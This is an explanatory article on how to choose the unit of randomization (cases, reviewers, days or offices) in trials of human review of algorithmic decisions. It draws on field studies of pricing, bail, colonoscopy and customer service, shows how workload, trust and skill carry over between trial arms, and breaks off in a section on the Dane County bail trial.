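# Choosing the unit of randomization in trials of human review of algorithms

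## The trial, its two arms and the units that can be randomized

In human review, a person (the reviewer) checks, changes or makes the decision on a case that an algorithm has already scored or decided. For example, a caseworker looks over a benefits claim that software has marked for refusal, or a judge reads a computed risk score before setting bail. Organisations add the check to catch the algorithm's mistakes and to bring in knowledge it lacks. But reviewers cost money and make mistakes too, so whether the check improves decisions in any given place is an open question.

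In a trial of human review, an organisation randomly divides work into two groups, called arms, and handles them differently. Because chance decides which work goes where, the arms start out alike on average, and a difference in outcomes larger than luck would produce should come from the handling. This holds only if what happens in one arm doesn't affect the other, which may not be true when the same people work on both. When the arm given to one case changes the outcome of another, trialists call it contamination and statisticians call it interference. The risk depends partly on whether the organisation randomizes single cases, reviewers, days or whole offices.

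### Two comparisons

Trials of human review make one of two comparisons, which are easy to confuse. Comparison A tests human review against automated-only processing, in which the algorithm's decision takes effect without anyone looking at the case. An organisation runs it to learn whether its reviewers are worth having. Comparison B keeps a reviewer on every case, but the software shows the algorithm's recommendation in one arm and hides it in the other. This tests whether the algorithm's advice helps the reviewers.

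Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, provides a large field example of comparison A. An algorithm prices most of its products, and managers may override the price. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens et al., 2024) reports two experiments in which the company blocked overrides in one arm and allowed them in the other. The pilot covered about 32,000 products whose overrides the company's own forecasts had ranked in the poorer half, and blocking those overrides raised profit. The larger experiment covered about 650,000 products without that filter, and blocking every override had no clear effect on profit because good overrides were lost along with bad ones. In the pilot, managers did not know about the experiment and kept proposing prices for both arms. The design therefore isolates the effect of the overrides on sales and profit, but it leaves out what managers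 would have done with their time if they had stopped proposing prices.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, ran a small online version of the same comparison with 292 participants. Some participants could only delegate a prediction completely, while others could adjust the recommendation they had chosen. The option to adjust made people more willing to use automated predictions but the resulting decisions less accurate.

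A much-analysed example of comparison B comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge deciding on bail received a risk score for some arrested people and not for others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, report that a single judge took part and saw the score only when the case number was even. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), an analysis of the trial, assumes that the judge's decision in one case does not depend on whether earlier cases came with a score. It includes only first arrests to make this assumption more plausible.

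Some trials resemble comparison A but compare an algorithm with people who work without it, not with people who check it. In the auto-lending experiment of *Rise of the Machines*, loans that an algorithm underwrote brought 10.2% higher profits than loans that people underwrote. This result does not show what would happen if people checked the algorithm's decisions. The eye-clinic trial in Bangladesh that Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) report in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* also makes this comparison. On 51 randomly chosen days, a diagnostic program completed the visits of diabetic patients in whom it found no eye disease. On 54 other days, specialists saw every patient without the program's diagnosis. The clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetic patients per hour of specialist time on the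 program's days and 1.14 on the others, because other patients took the places that came free. Unlike the Zalando experiments, this trial measured what specialists did with the time they gained.

The two comparisons also create different problems for a trial. Under comparison A, reviewers don't see the cases in the automated-only arm, so the trial itself changes their workload. Under comparison B, the number of cases reviewers see stays the same, and the more likely problem is that they carry habits from cases with a recommendation over to cases without one.

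### What chance assigns, and what it does not

An imaginary benefits agency has 24 reviewers in four offices of six. Each reviewer handles 40 cases a day, so over 20 working days the agency decides 24 × 40 × 20 = 19,200 cases. It gets 10% of them, or 1,920, wrong. The numbers are round, but agencies like this ordinarily have few reviewers and many cases.

The unit of randomization is the thing that chance assigns to an arm. The agency has four plausible candidates.

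- **Cases.** The software draws an arm for each of the 19,200 cases as it arrives, so every reviewer meets both arms, often within the same hour.
- **Reviewers.** A draw at the start puts 12 reviewers in each arm for all 20 days, and each reviewer's 800 cases follow.
- **Days.** The whole agency works in one arm on ten days drawn at random and in the other arm on the remaining ten, with 960 cases each day.
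- **Offices.** Two of the four offices work in one arm for the whole period and two in the other, with 4,800 cases in each office.

When a reviewer is in the automated-only arm of comparison A, the algorithm's decisions on the cases that would have gone to that reviewer take effect without human review, and the reviewer does other work.

Randomizing larger units cuts the number of units from 19,200 to 24, 20 or 4, which reduces precision because cases that share a reviewer or a day tend to resemble each other. However, a larger unit keeps more of the contamination inside a single arm. Pletcher, Flaherman and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Electronic Health Record Interventions*, describe the same trade-off for hospital software, where the unit can be a patient encounter, a clinician, a team, a ward or a clinic. Practical limits can settle the choice before any statistical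 comparison. In their trial of a set of suggested admission orders for lung patients, they considered randomizing admitting teams, but the hospital's records did not fully specify who belonged to which team. They instead randomized single hospital stays and planned to deal with possible contamination in the analysis. Pletcher and colleagues also advise using a random-number generator instead of a stand-in that staff can predict, such as an odd or even record number. The Dane County trial used a stand-in of this kind.

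The unit of randomization is easy to confuse with the recipient of the intervention, which a trial protocol also has to name. In comparison B the recipient is the reviewer, who sees a recommendation or does not, but the outcome is measured on the case, as whether the decision was right for a particular claimant. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, regard this split as a property that distinguishes algorithmic assistance from, say, a new drug, which the patient both takes and responds to. The algorithm can affect the claimant only through the reviewer's behaviour, so a trial may find no effect because the recommendations are poor or because reviewers ignore good ones.

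The unit that is randomized need not be the unit that receives the intervention or the unit on which the outcome is measured. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) gives two medical examples in which the unit of randomization is the general practice. One trial randomized practices to test cancer screening, which individual patients receive. Another planned to randomize practices to test an educational programme, which the doctors receive.

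The last unit is the unit of analysis, which is what one row of the data represents when the statistician compares the arms. If the agency randomizes its 24 reviewers, it can still analyse 19,200 rows, one per case, provided the method accounts for the similarity among cases handled by the same reviewer. It can also reduce the data to one error rate per reviewer and compare those 24 rates. It can't treat the 19,200 cases as if each had been randomized separately, because it made only 24 random assignments.

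A single trial can randomize two units at once. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) studied legal analysts who process cases against firms at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. The trial randomly assigned some analysts to get their caseload from an algorithm, while the others got lists drawn up by managers. Separately, it randomized case by case whether the analyst saw a suggested completion date. Each treatment was randomized by the unit it applied to, which was the analyst for caseloads and the case for dates. The algorithm allotted work and did not decide cases, so this was not a trial of human review, but the same reasoning applies to such trials. Algorithmic caseloads lowered the share of cases finished on time by about 5 percentage points from a base of about 40%, while suggested dates raised it by about 4 points.

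### The full-deployment effect

An agency that runs comparison A usually wants to choose between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. The quantity that bears on this choice is the full-deployment effect: the difference in outcomes between treating every case one way and treating every case the other way. Write Y<sub>i</sub>(all) for the outcome of case i if every case gets the treatment, and Y<sub>i</sub>(none) for its outcome if no case does. Over N cases,

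$$\text{full-deployment effect} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,Y_i(\text{all}) - Y_i(\text{none})\,\right]$$

The idea has several names. Wang and Baiocchi call it the global treatment effect. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) uses "global average treatment effect" and "total treatment effect", and *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) adds "general-equilibrium effect" and "all-or-nothing effect". All of these terms compare the same two scenarios. An agency can't be in both at once, so every trial has to estimate the difference from some mixture of the two.

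When a trial randomly assigns half the cases to each arm, it compares treated and untreated cases in a setting where half of all cases are treated. This comparison gives the full-deployment effect if cases do not affect one another, but it may not if they do.

Suppose the agency's reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong at their normal 40 cases a day, and the algorithm alone would get 13% wrong. Full review then beats full automation by 3 points, or 576 errors over 19,200 cases. If the trial randomizes cases, half of them bypass the reviewers, who are left with 20 a day and take longer over each. If their error rate falls to 8% as a result, the measured gap is 5 points, or 960 errors. Both arms' error rates are correct for the month of the trial, but the agency would not see that gap if it reviewed every case, because reviewers had the extra time only while the algorithm was handling half the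 load.

Comparison B can go wrong in the opposite direction. Raji and Liu give a model with two judges who are identical except in the cases they receive. When the recommendation conflicts with a judge's own view, the judge follows it with probability b + a × s, where s is the share of past cases on which the judge saw a recommendation. Judges therefore rely on recommendations more when they see them more often. Let ρ be the average amount by which decisions would move if judges always followed the recommendation. Under full deployment, s is 1 and the effect is (b + a)ρ. If each judge sees recommendations on half the cases, s is one half and the trial finds only (b + a/2)ρ. With b = 0.3, a = 0.4 and ρ = 10 percentage points, the trial finds 5 points, while full deployment would give 7. Showing one judge recommendations on every case and the other on none treats the same number of cases and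 recovers the 7 points. The model does not establish that real judges behave this way, and Raji and Liu's simulations reuse the Dane County data with responses that the model generates. It does show that this simple dependence on past exposure is enough to make a correctly randomized trial miss the effect of full deployment.

Whether the half-treated trial overstates or understates the effect depends on how reviewers behave. Raji and Liu also model judges who grow less responsive as high-risk warnings pile up, and there the trial overstates the effect. The usual advice on medical trials is different. Hemming and Taljaard call the impact of contamination predictable, since control patients who inadvertently get the treatment shrink the difference between the arms. In a trial of review, the treatment can give the reviewer more time or different habits without reaching any control case, and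 either can widen or narrow the difference. For comparison B, Wang and Baiocchi prove more generally that the ordinary comparison of arms in a case-randomized trial is biased for the full-deployment effect if outcomes steadily improve, or steadily worsen, with the number of assisted cases a reviewer has already handled.

If an agency plans to save money by permanently sending a random half of its cases to review, a trial that randomizes cases half and half measures the effect it needs, rather than the full-deployment effect. The effect can also change over time, so a 20-day trial measures it only for the first 20 days. Wang and Baiocchi define the effect separately for each point in a trial, because the gap between always and never having assistance may differ between a reviewer's tenth case and eight-hundredth.

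### What existing trials randomize

Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed how researchers have designed such trials. They searched papers from January 2023 to June 2026 and included 274 trials from 246 papers. Each trial had to compare assisted with unassisted human decisions, and they left out studies in which the algorithm decides alone. The counts therefore cover comparison B but not comparison A.

| What chance assigned | Trials | Share | How the trials used it |
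|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers (reviewers) | 189 | 69.0% | 124 kept each person in one arm; 65 had each person work in both arms in turn |
| Single decisions (cases) | 52 | 19.0% | 46 mixed the arms case by case; 6 grouped the cases into blocks, such as days |
| Clusters of decision-makers | 11 | 4.0% | 8 kept each cluster in one arm; 3 switched clusters between arms during the trial |
| Nothing | 21 | 7.7% | Everyone did the task first without the algorithm, then with it |
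| Not stated | 1 | 0.4% | |

These figures are approximate. Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, ran the search and screened the papers, and one of the two researchers then checked what it had extracted. The researcher removed 43 of 289 papers and changed the entry for the unit of randomization 64 times, but did not check the papers Elicit had screened out, so any it wrongly excluded are missing from the figures.

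The popularity of reviewers as the unit is also weak evidence of what works inside an agency. Of the 274 trials, 206 took place in a laboratory or used written case descriptions, and a researcher who recruits participants online can add another hundred far more easily than an office can hire them. The median trial had 89 decision-makers. Among trials that randomized single decisions, the median was 27.5, close to the agency's 24, which suggests that researchers randomize cases when they have few decision-makers.

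All 274 trials included people who used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect of assistance changed with repeated exposure or lasted after the assistance stopped. Participants in most trials had little time to form habits. The median decision-maker made 28 decisions, fewer than a reviewer at the agency makes on the first day.

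## How the arms contaminate each other through workload, trust and skill

The arm assigned to one case can affect another case only through something the two share. Usually they share a reviewer, who brings to both the same working hours, opinion of the algorithm, skill and sense of how similar cases should be decided. Cases with different reviewers can also affect each other through what colleagues tell one another. Trialists call the effect of earlier assignments on later decisions carryover.

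### Workload

In comparison A, the trial frees reviewers' time, which makes review look better than it would in full deployment and can reverse the conclusion. In an office busier than the example agency, each reviewer might have 80 cases in an eight-hour day, or 6 minutes a case. If a trial sends a random half of the cases to automated-only processing and nothing replaces them, the reviewer has 12 minutes for each of the remaining 40.

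Suppose an office has 80 cases a day and one reviewer, who has 6 minutes per case when reviewing all of them and 12 minutes when a trial assigns half to the algorithm alone. The reviewer gets 14% of cases wrong at 6 minutes and 10% wrong at 12, while the algorithm gets 13% wrong. Review therefore looks better in the trial, with a 10% error rate against 13%. But reviewing all 80 cases would produce 11.2 errors a day, compared with 10.4 if the algorithm handled them all and 9.2 under the trial's half-and-half split. An office that adopted full review because of the trial result would make more errors than under either alternative.

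Managers can keep the time per case steady by giving reviewers cases from a backlog to fill their freed time, although this shortens the queue, which changes waiting times in both arms. If they don't need to know how reviewers would use the freed time, they can also prevent contamination through workload as Zalando did, by having reviewers decide every case and ignoring the decisions in one arm.

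In comparison B the number of cases stays the same, but a recommendation can change how long each one takes. Suppose it cuts the example agency's review time from 12 minutes a case to 8. A reviewer with 20 assisted and 20 unassisted cases saves 80 minutes, and if the reviewer spends all of that time on the unassisted cases, each gets 16 minutes. The unassisted arm then does better than it would if the agency had no algorithm, and the trial understates the benefit of assistance.

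Attention can also shift between cases that a person handles at the same time. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a field experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, whose customer-service agents often run several chats at once. The company gave randomly chosen agents an AI assistant that drafts a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of a chat. Among the top fifth of agents, those using the assistant spent more time away from the current chat and replied more slowly later in it, and more of their customers came straight back with their problem. Because Alibaba randomized agents, this shift stayed within one arm. If it had randomized chats, using the assistant in one chat could have increased or reduced the attention an agent gave to an unassisted chat.

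Workload effects fade quickly in both comparisons, because time per case returns to normal as soon as the caseload does. Backlogs last longer. If a reviewer finishes one arm 20 cases behind and can clear 4 a day beyond new arrivals, the backlog delays cases in the next arm for five days. Giving one arm's cases priority in the queue also makes the other arm's cases wait longer.

### Trust in the algorithm

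A reviewer who sees recommendations forms an opinion of them and applies it to later cases, so trust is mainly a problem for comparison B. Raji and Liu describe models in which reliance depends on exposure, on the number of warnings, or on errors. In the error model, a judge is less likely to follow a conflicting recommendation when a larger share of the judge's past cases had recommendations that proved wrong.

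The design of a trial affects how much reviewers trust the algorithm. Suppose a reviewer initially follows the algorithm with probability 0.7, and this falls by 2 percentage points for each percentage point of cases in which the reviewer sees the algorithm make a mistake. If the algorithm is wrong 13% of the time, a reviewer who sees every recommendation will follow it with probability 0.44. A reviewer who sees recommendations for only half the cases will see mistakes in 6.5% of cases and follow the algorithm with probability 0.57. Reviewers in a trial that shows recommendations for half the cases would therefore follow the algorithm more readily than they would in full deployment.

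Reviewers must find out that the algorithm was wrong before its errors can change their trust in it. In four experiments, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether people adjust their reliance on an AI adviser over repeated conversations. People adjusted only when the experimenters told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. True claims had an advantage over false ones only in interactive conversations with people who were already confident of the true answer. A caseworker who seldom learns whether a refusal was correct may therefore adjust slowly or not at all, while an experienced one may notice errors without being told.

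Early errors may matter more than later ones. Wang and Baiocchi cite work by Chacon and colleagues (2022) and Nourani and colleagues (2020) in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people rely on it less in later decisions. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites findings that first impressions shape reliance and that users give visible failures more weight than successes. Two reviewers using the same software could therefore come to trust it differently if one of them saw a bad recommendation early on.

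Trust matters less in comparison A, because reviewers never see the cases in the automated-only arm. They still form a view of the algorithm from the cases they check, as they would under full review, but they learn about it more slowly because they see half as many of its decisions. They may also infer that it is reliable because their employer lets it decide some cases alone.

The speed at which trust fades depends on how long reviewers remember past exposure. Wang and Baiocchi model this with a running score S, which updates at each case:

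$$S_t = \rho\,S_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,Z_{t-1}$$

Here Z is 1 if the previous case came with a recommendation and 0 if it did not, and ρ is at least 0 and less than 1. After assistance stops, the score is multiplied by ρ with each case. With ρ = 0.9 it halves in about 7 cases, which take the agency's reviewers under an hour and a half. With ρ = 0.99 it halves in 69 cases, a little under two working days, and with ρ = 0.999 in 693 cases, or 17 working days. The model does not set ρ, so its value has to come from evidence about real reviewers.

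### Skill, gained or lost

In comparison B, reviewers who rely on the recommendations get less practice at judging cases alone, while those who study the recommendations may learn from them. Either way, their unassisted decisions change, so the unassisted arm no longer shows how people work when they have never had the algorithm.

In Comparison A, reviewers can lose skill if they stop reviewing. When the agency randomizes reviewers, 12 of them do other work for 20 days and may be slower or less accurate when they return. This harms the trial only if the agency later moves them into the review arm. When the agency randomizes cases, every reviewer still decides about 20 cases a day, which is probably enough to stay in practice.

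Effects on skill should last longer than effects on workload or trust, because people need practice to regain an ability and may retain what they have learned for a long time. However, an apparent loss of skill may be a change of habit, which can reverse much sooner.

### The wish to be consistent, and talk between colleagues

Raji and Liu argue that people who make many similar decisions prefer to follow one policy rather than change their approach from case to case. This affects comparison B when the same reviewer works in both arms. The Dane County judge, who saw a risk score on only some cases, could have ignored the scores, or worked out what tends to produce a high score and applied that pattern to the unscored cases. Either response would shrink the difference between arms. Wang and Baiocchi note that an earlier analysis of that trial found no sign that decisions depended on the treatment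 of previous cases, but its authors acknowledged that the test may have been too weak to detect this.

Under comparison A, no reviewer decides cases in both arms, so this channel is weak. A reviewer who hears that the algorithm has refused one claimant might still hesitate to approve a similar claim. The conflict ends when reviewers stop deciding cases in both arms, although they can keep using a rule of thumb they drew from the scores after they stop seeing them.

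Talk between colleagues can contaminate a trial even when each reviewer stays in one arm. In comparison B, a reviewer with the software can read a recommendation aloud to a neighbour without it, or mention that the software often flags missing payslips. In comparison A, reviewers may exchange tips about the algorithm's typical mistakes, but this contaminates the trial only if they would not have had the same conversations under full review. Hiding the recommendations immediately stops reviewers from reading them aloud, but reviewers can still remember the tips, so the effect of the tips may not fade during the trial.

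Shared staff and communication between arms are common in medical trials. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* (Magill, Knight and colleagues, 2019) examined 234 trials of mental-health treatments. In 82 trials (35%), the researchers named staff who gave the active treatment to control patients as a source of contamination, and in 76 of these the same clinician treated both arms. Researchers named communication between the arms in 79 trials (34%). This was mostly among patients, but involved clinicians in 22 trials. Only 23 trials counted the control patients who had received the treatment, and the median share was 13%. If those patients got the full benefit, a true difference of 10 points would be measured as 8.7. However, Magill and colleagues found little evidence that trials which randomized groups to prevent contamination reported larger effects.

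### Four effects of assistance

Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of assistance at first use from its effect through habit. Their definitions apply to comparison B and assume that a reviewer's decisions depend only on the assignments of that reviewer's own cases, so reviewers cannot influence each other by talking or sharing a queue. Y<sub>t</sub>(past, now) is the share of right decisions that reviewers would make on their t-th case. "Past" is whether they had assistance on every earlier case or on none, and "now" is whether they have it on this one.

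$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{full-deployment effect} \quad \tau_t &= Y_t(\text{always, with}) - Y_t(\text{never, without})\\
\text{immediate effect} \quad \delta_t &= Y_t(\text{never, with}) - Y_t(\text{never, without})\\
\text{habituation effect} \quad \Delta_t &= Y_t(\text{always, with}) - Y_t(\text{never, with})\\
\text{skilling effect} \quad \lambda_t &= Y_t(\text{always, without}) - Y_t(\text{never, without})
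\end{aligned}
$$

The immediate effect is the change in outcome when reviewers first get the algorithm at case t. The habituation effect is the difference in outcome between reviewers who have used it all along and first-time users. Y<sub>t</sub>(never, with) cancels when the two effects are added, so τ<sub>t</sub> = δ<sub>t</sub> + Δ<sub>t</sub>. The skilling effect is the effect that remains after assistance is withdrawn. If it is negative, reviewers who lose the algorithm do worse than if they had never had it.

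Suppose reviewers who have never used the algorithm get 90% of cases right. With it, they get 93% right at first and 91% after long use, but only 86% if they then lose it. The immediate effect is +3 points, the habituation effect −2, the full-deployment effect +1 and the skilling effect −4. A trial comparing assisted with unassisted decisions by these habituated reviewers would show a gain of 5 points, from 86% to 91%. Four of those points arise because long use lowered the reviewers' unassisted accuracy from 90% to 86%.

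When the immediate and habituation effects have opposite signs, a trial's result depends on how long it runs. The table gives an invented example of each combination, with effects in percentage points of correct decisions.

| Immediate | Habituation | Full deployment | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −2 | +1 | The algorithm helps at once, and repeated use removes part of the benefit |
| +3 | −5 | −2 | The algorithm helps at once, but repeated use makes decisions worse than without it |
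| −2 | +5 | +3 | The algorithm does harm until reviewers learn to use it |
| −2 | +1 | −1 | Reviewers learn to use it, but not enough to undo the harm |

A very short trial would reject the algorithm in the third row and adopt the one in the second. When an algorithm does harm at first but helps later, Wang and Baiocchi suggest giving reviewers realistic training before they use it on actual cases, or making the interface easier to learn. When an early benefit shrinks, reviewers may have begun to accept every recommendation or to ignore them all. The signs alone cannot show which has happened, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews.

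The full-deployment effect can also change for reasons other than habituation. Suppose it is 2 points on the first day and 5 on the last, and reviewers who first get the algorithm on the last day gain 3. Then 1 point of the 3-point increase comes from changed circumstances, such as a different mix of cases or reviewers' growing experience of the job, and the other 2 come from habituation. To separate the two, a trial needs some reviewers who start using the algorithm late. To measure the skilling effect, it also needs some who lose access to the algorithm.

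### What happens when assistance stops

Ni and colleagues also found carryover within chats. Alibaba's assistant worked only in the opening stage, yet agents who had it also replied faster and wrote a larger share of the messages in the later stages. A chat with a clear opening may simply be easier to finish, or the agents' manner may have changed, and only that change would carry over to the next customer.

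Longer-term evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, the share after removal was no different from the initial share. For the six experienced doctors, the shares in the three periods were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

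Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The phases also came in a fixed order, so the less experienced doctors' ordinary progress over the three and a half years of the study could have hidden a loss of skill.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized online experiments with 1,222 participants. One group solved problems with a chatbot that had the answers, and the other worked alone. After 10 to 15 minutes the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. In the first experiment, on fractions, the chatbot group solved 57% of them and the control group 74%. This gap is probably too large, because the researchers excluded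 people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, and weak participants with a chatbot could pass by copying answers. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a test beforehand, and the chatbot group solved 71% against the control group's 77%. In the third, on reading comprehension, the chatbot group scored 76% and the control group 89%.

The drop in the second experiment was concentrated among the 61% of chatbot users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this difference may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups. Their pay also didn't depend on answering correctly, which gave them less reason to persist than a caseworker whose decisions have consequences.

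The most direct evidence of a contaminated control arm comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres took part in a randomized trial in which the date determined whether polyp-detection software was switched on. Budzyń and colleagues analysed only examinations without the software, by 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, on days when it was off, they found at least one in 145 of 648 examinations (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

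This is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the researchers excluded the first 100 at each centre after the software arrived. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that this heavier workload could explain the drop in detection by itself. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found lower odds of detection, but that adjustment does not remove the effect of a busier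 schedule.

The two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about the software. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations on days when it was on. If the heavier workload lowered detection equally on all days, the fair comparison is with days when the software was off, and the software raises detection by 2.9 percentage points. If using the software caused the drop on days when it was off, the fair comparison is with the period before it arrived, and the software lowers detection by 3.1 points. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials of such software may have exaggerated its benefit in the same way, because the doctors in the control arms were already used to it.

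Other researchers accept the drop but dispute what it means. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, in which a clinician accepts a wrong suggestion on the spot, from skill reallocation, in which clinicians gradually practise less of what the tool does well and turn their attention to other parts of the task. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish researchers describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, discussed by Pedersen and colleagues, found that detection without the software did not decline after doctors began to use it, although the doctors may also have improved through ordinary learning over that time.

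Assistance can also leave people better at their work. Technical-support agents at one company had an AI tool that suggested replies and sometimes failed without warning. During these outages, agents who had used it were still more productive than before they had it. The gain was larger among agents who had used it longer and among those who had followed its suggestions more closely. Managers decided which agents got the tool and when, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized withdrawal would provide, but it suggests the skilling effect can be positive.

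### How long the effects last

Carryover can start within minutes. Liu and colleagues' participants did worse after 15 minutes of help, but the researchers tested them immediately, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasted. Even a ten-minute effect would matter in a trial that alternates arms case by case.

If the software caused the drop in the Polish study, its effect lasts from one day to the next, because the doctors did worse on days when the software was off all day. A trial that switches arms daily could not rely on a night's rest to remove the effect.

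Evidence for longer periods is thin and mixed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Polish one because they tested doctors after the software was permanently removed, while the Polish doctors kept using it on other days. The loss may therefore disappear once exposure ends. In the Norwegian data, the average examination after removal came about four months later than the average assisted one for experienced doctors, and about six months later for the others, so a loss that lasted a few weeks would barely affect those averages. The support agents' gains appeared during interruptions in a tool they went on using, so they do not show how long people keep what they learned.

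None of these studies tracks performance day by day after withdrawal, which a designer would need to choose a gap between arms. The agency can expect the workload effect to end within a day unless there is a backlog, but it can't assume the same for trust or skill. Discarding data from the first hours after a switch (the burn-in) may therefore not be enough.

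## Randomizing cases

Randomizing cases exposes a trial to every kind of contamination that passes through a shared reviewer. But it gives the agency the most precise comparison its caseload allows, and it requires only a short rule in the software that receives the cases.

### Assigning cases to arms

The agency should assign each case to a reviewer before randomizing it to an arm. If staff know a case's arm when they assign it, they can give the difficult claims in one arm to the best reviewers. In comparison A, every case should get a named reviewer at this stage, even if nobody will review it, so that both arms have the same mix of each reviewer's usual work.

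The software can then take the arm from a list that a random-number generator produced in advance, or compute it with a hash function. A hash function is a formula that turns any input into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same input. The software joins the case number to a secret key, hashes them and picks the arm from the result. This method needs no stored list, and a case that staff close and reopen returns to its original arm. The key stops anyone who knows the formula from working out the arm in advance. If the same person may apply several times, the software can use the person's identifier in place of the case number, which keeps all of that person's claims in one arm.

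Independent draws leave some imbalance between the arms. A reviewer with 800 cases over 20 days will usually have between 372 and 428 in a given arm, which is harmless. But on a single day with 40 cases, the number will usually be between 14 and 26, so in comparison A the reviewer's workload will jump from day to day. The agency can prevent this by stratifying by reviewer, with a separate list for each one made up of small blocks that contain equal numbers from both arms in random order. The block size should vary, because a reviewer who knows that every block has four cases, and has seen two with a recommendation and one without, can tell that the fourth will have none. A hash cannot balance the arms in this way, so it suits comparison B better.

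If the agency assigns arms by odd and even case numbers instead, a clerk who wants a claim reviewed can wait for the right number before registering it. Case numbers may also be related to features of the claims. If an office registers couples one after the other, the first partner's claim may tend to get an odd number. And if the audit department checks even-numbered files, only one arm will be audited.

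Even perfect randomization fails if staff move cases between arms afterwards. Suppose the agency runs comparison A with 9,600 cases in each arm and keeps reviewers' workload steady. Reviewers get 10% of cases wrong and the algorithm 13%. Staff send 480 suspicious cases from the automated-only arm to reviewers. The algorithm got 192 of these wrong, and the reviewers correct half of those errors. The measured benefit of review then depends on which arm the analyst counts the 480 cases in.

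| Treatment of the 480 cases | Errors, automated-only | Errors, review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff leave them alone | 13.0% | 10.0% | 3.0 points |
| Staff move them; analyst counts them in the original arm | 12.0% | 10.0% | 2.0 points |
| Staff move them; analyst drops them | 11.6% | 10.0% | 1.6 points |
| Staff move them; analyst counts them as reviewed | 11.6% | 10.5% | 1.1 points |

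Counting cases in their original arm is the best of the three repairs, because it is the only one that keeps the cases in each arm similar. But it measures a policy that lets staff transfer suspicious cases to human review, rather than automated-only processing. The software should therefore block transfers during the trial and log every request for one. If the law entitles claimants to a human decision on request, the agency has to allow those transfers and report how many there were.

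### Comparing cases within one reviewer

Reviewers differ in skill, and randomizing cases stops those differences from distorting comparison B. Suppose the agency's 24 reviewers get 10% of cases wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points between reviewers. If the agency shows recommendations to 12 reviewers and hides them from the other 12, one group will probably be more accurate by chance. This chance difference between the groups' error rates has a standard deviation of 3 × √(2/12) = 1.2 points, and giving each reviewer more cases does not reduce it.

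If the agency randomizes cases, each reviewer handles about 400 in each arm. A weak reviewer's extra errors fall equally on both arms and cancel when the analyst subtracts one from the other. Differences between days cancel too, since both arms run every day. The remaining error comes from chance in individual cases and here has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 9,600), or 0.43 points. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, making reviewers differ more increased the error of a design that assigns reviewers to arms but did not change the error of the case-randomized design.

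In comparison A, only one arm has reviewers, so differences in their skill cannot cancel. Randomizing cases still helps, because all 24 reviewers work in the review arm, so the result describes the whole staff instead of a random half. Differences in the claims do cancel, because a reviewer who specialises in complicated disability claims sends the same mix of claims to both arms.

### The Dane County trial

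*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the bail trial in Dane County as the first real-world randomized trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. The scores come from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses criminal history and age, but not sex or race, to rate an arrested person's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A further set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the person on a signed promise to return.

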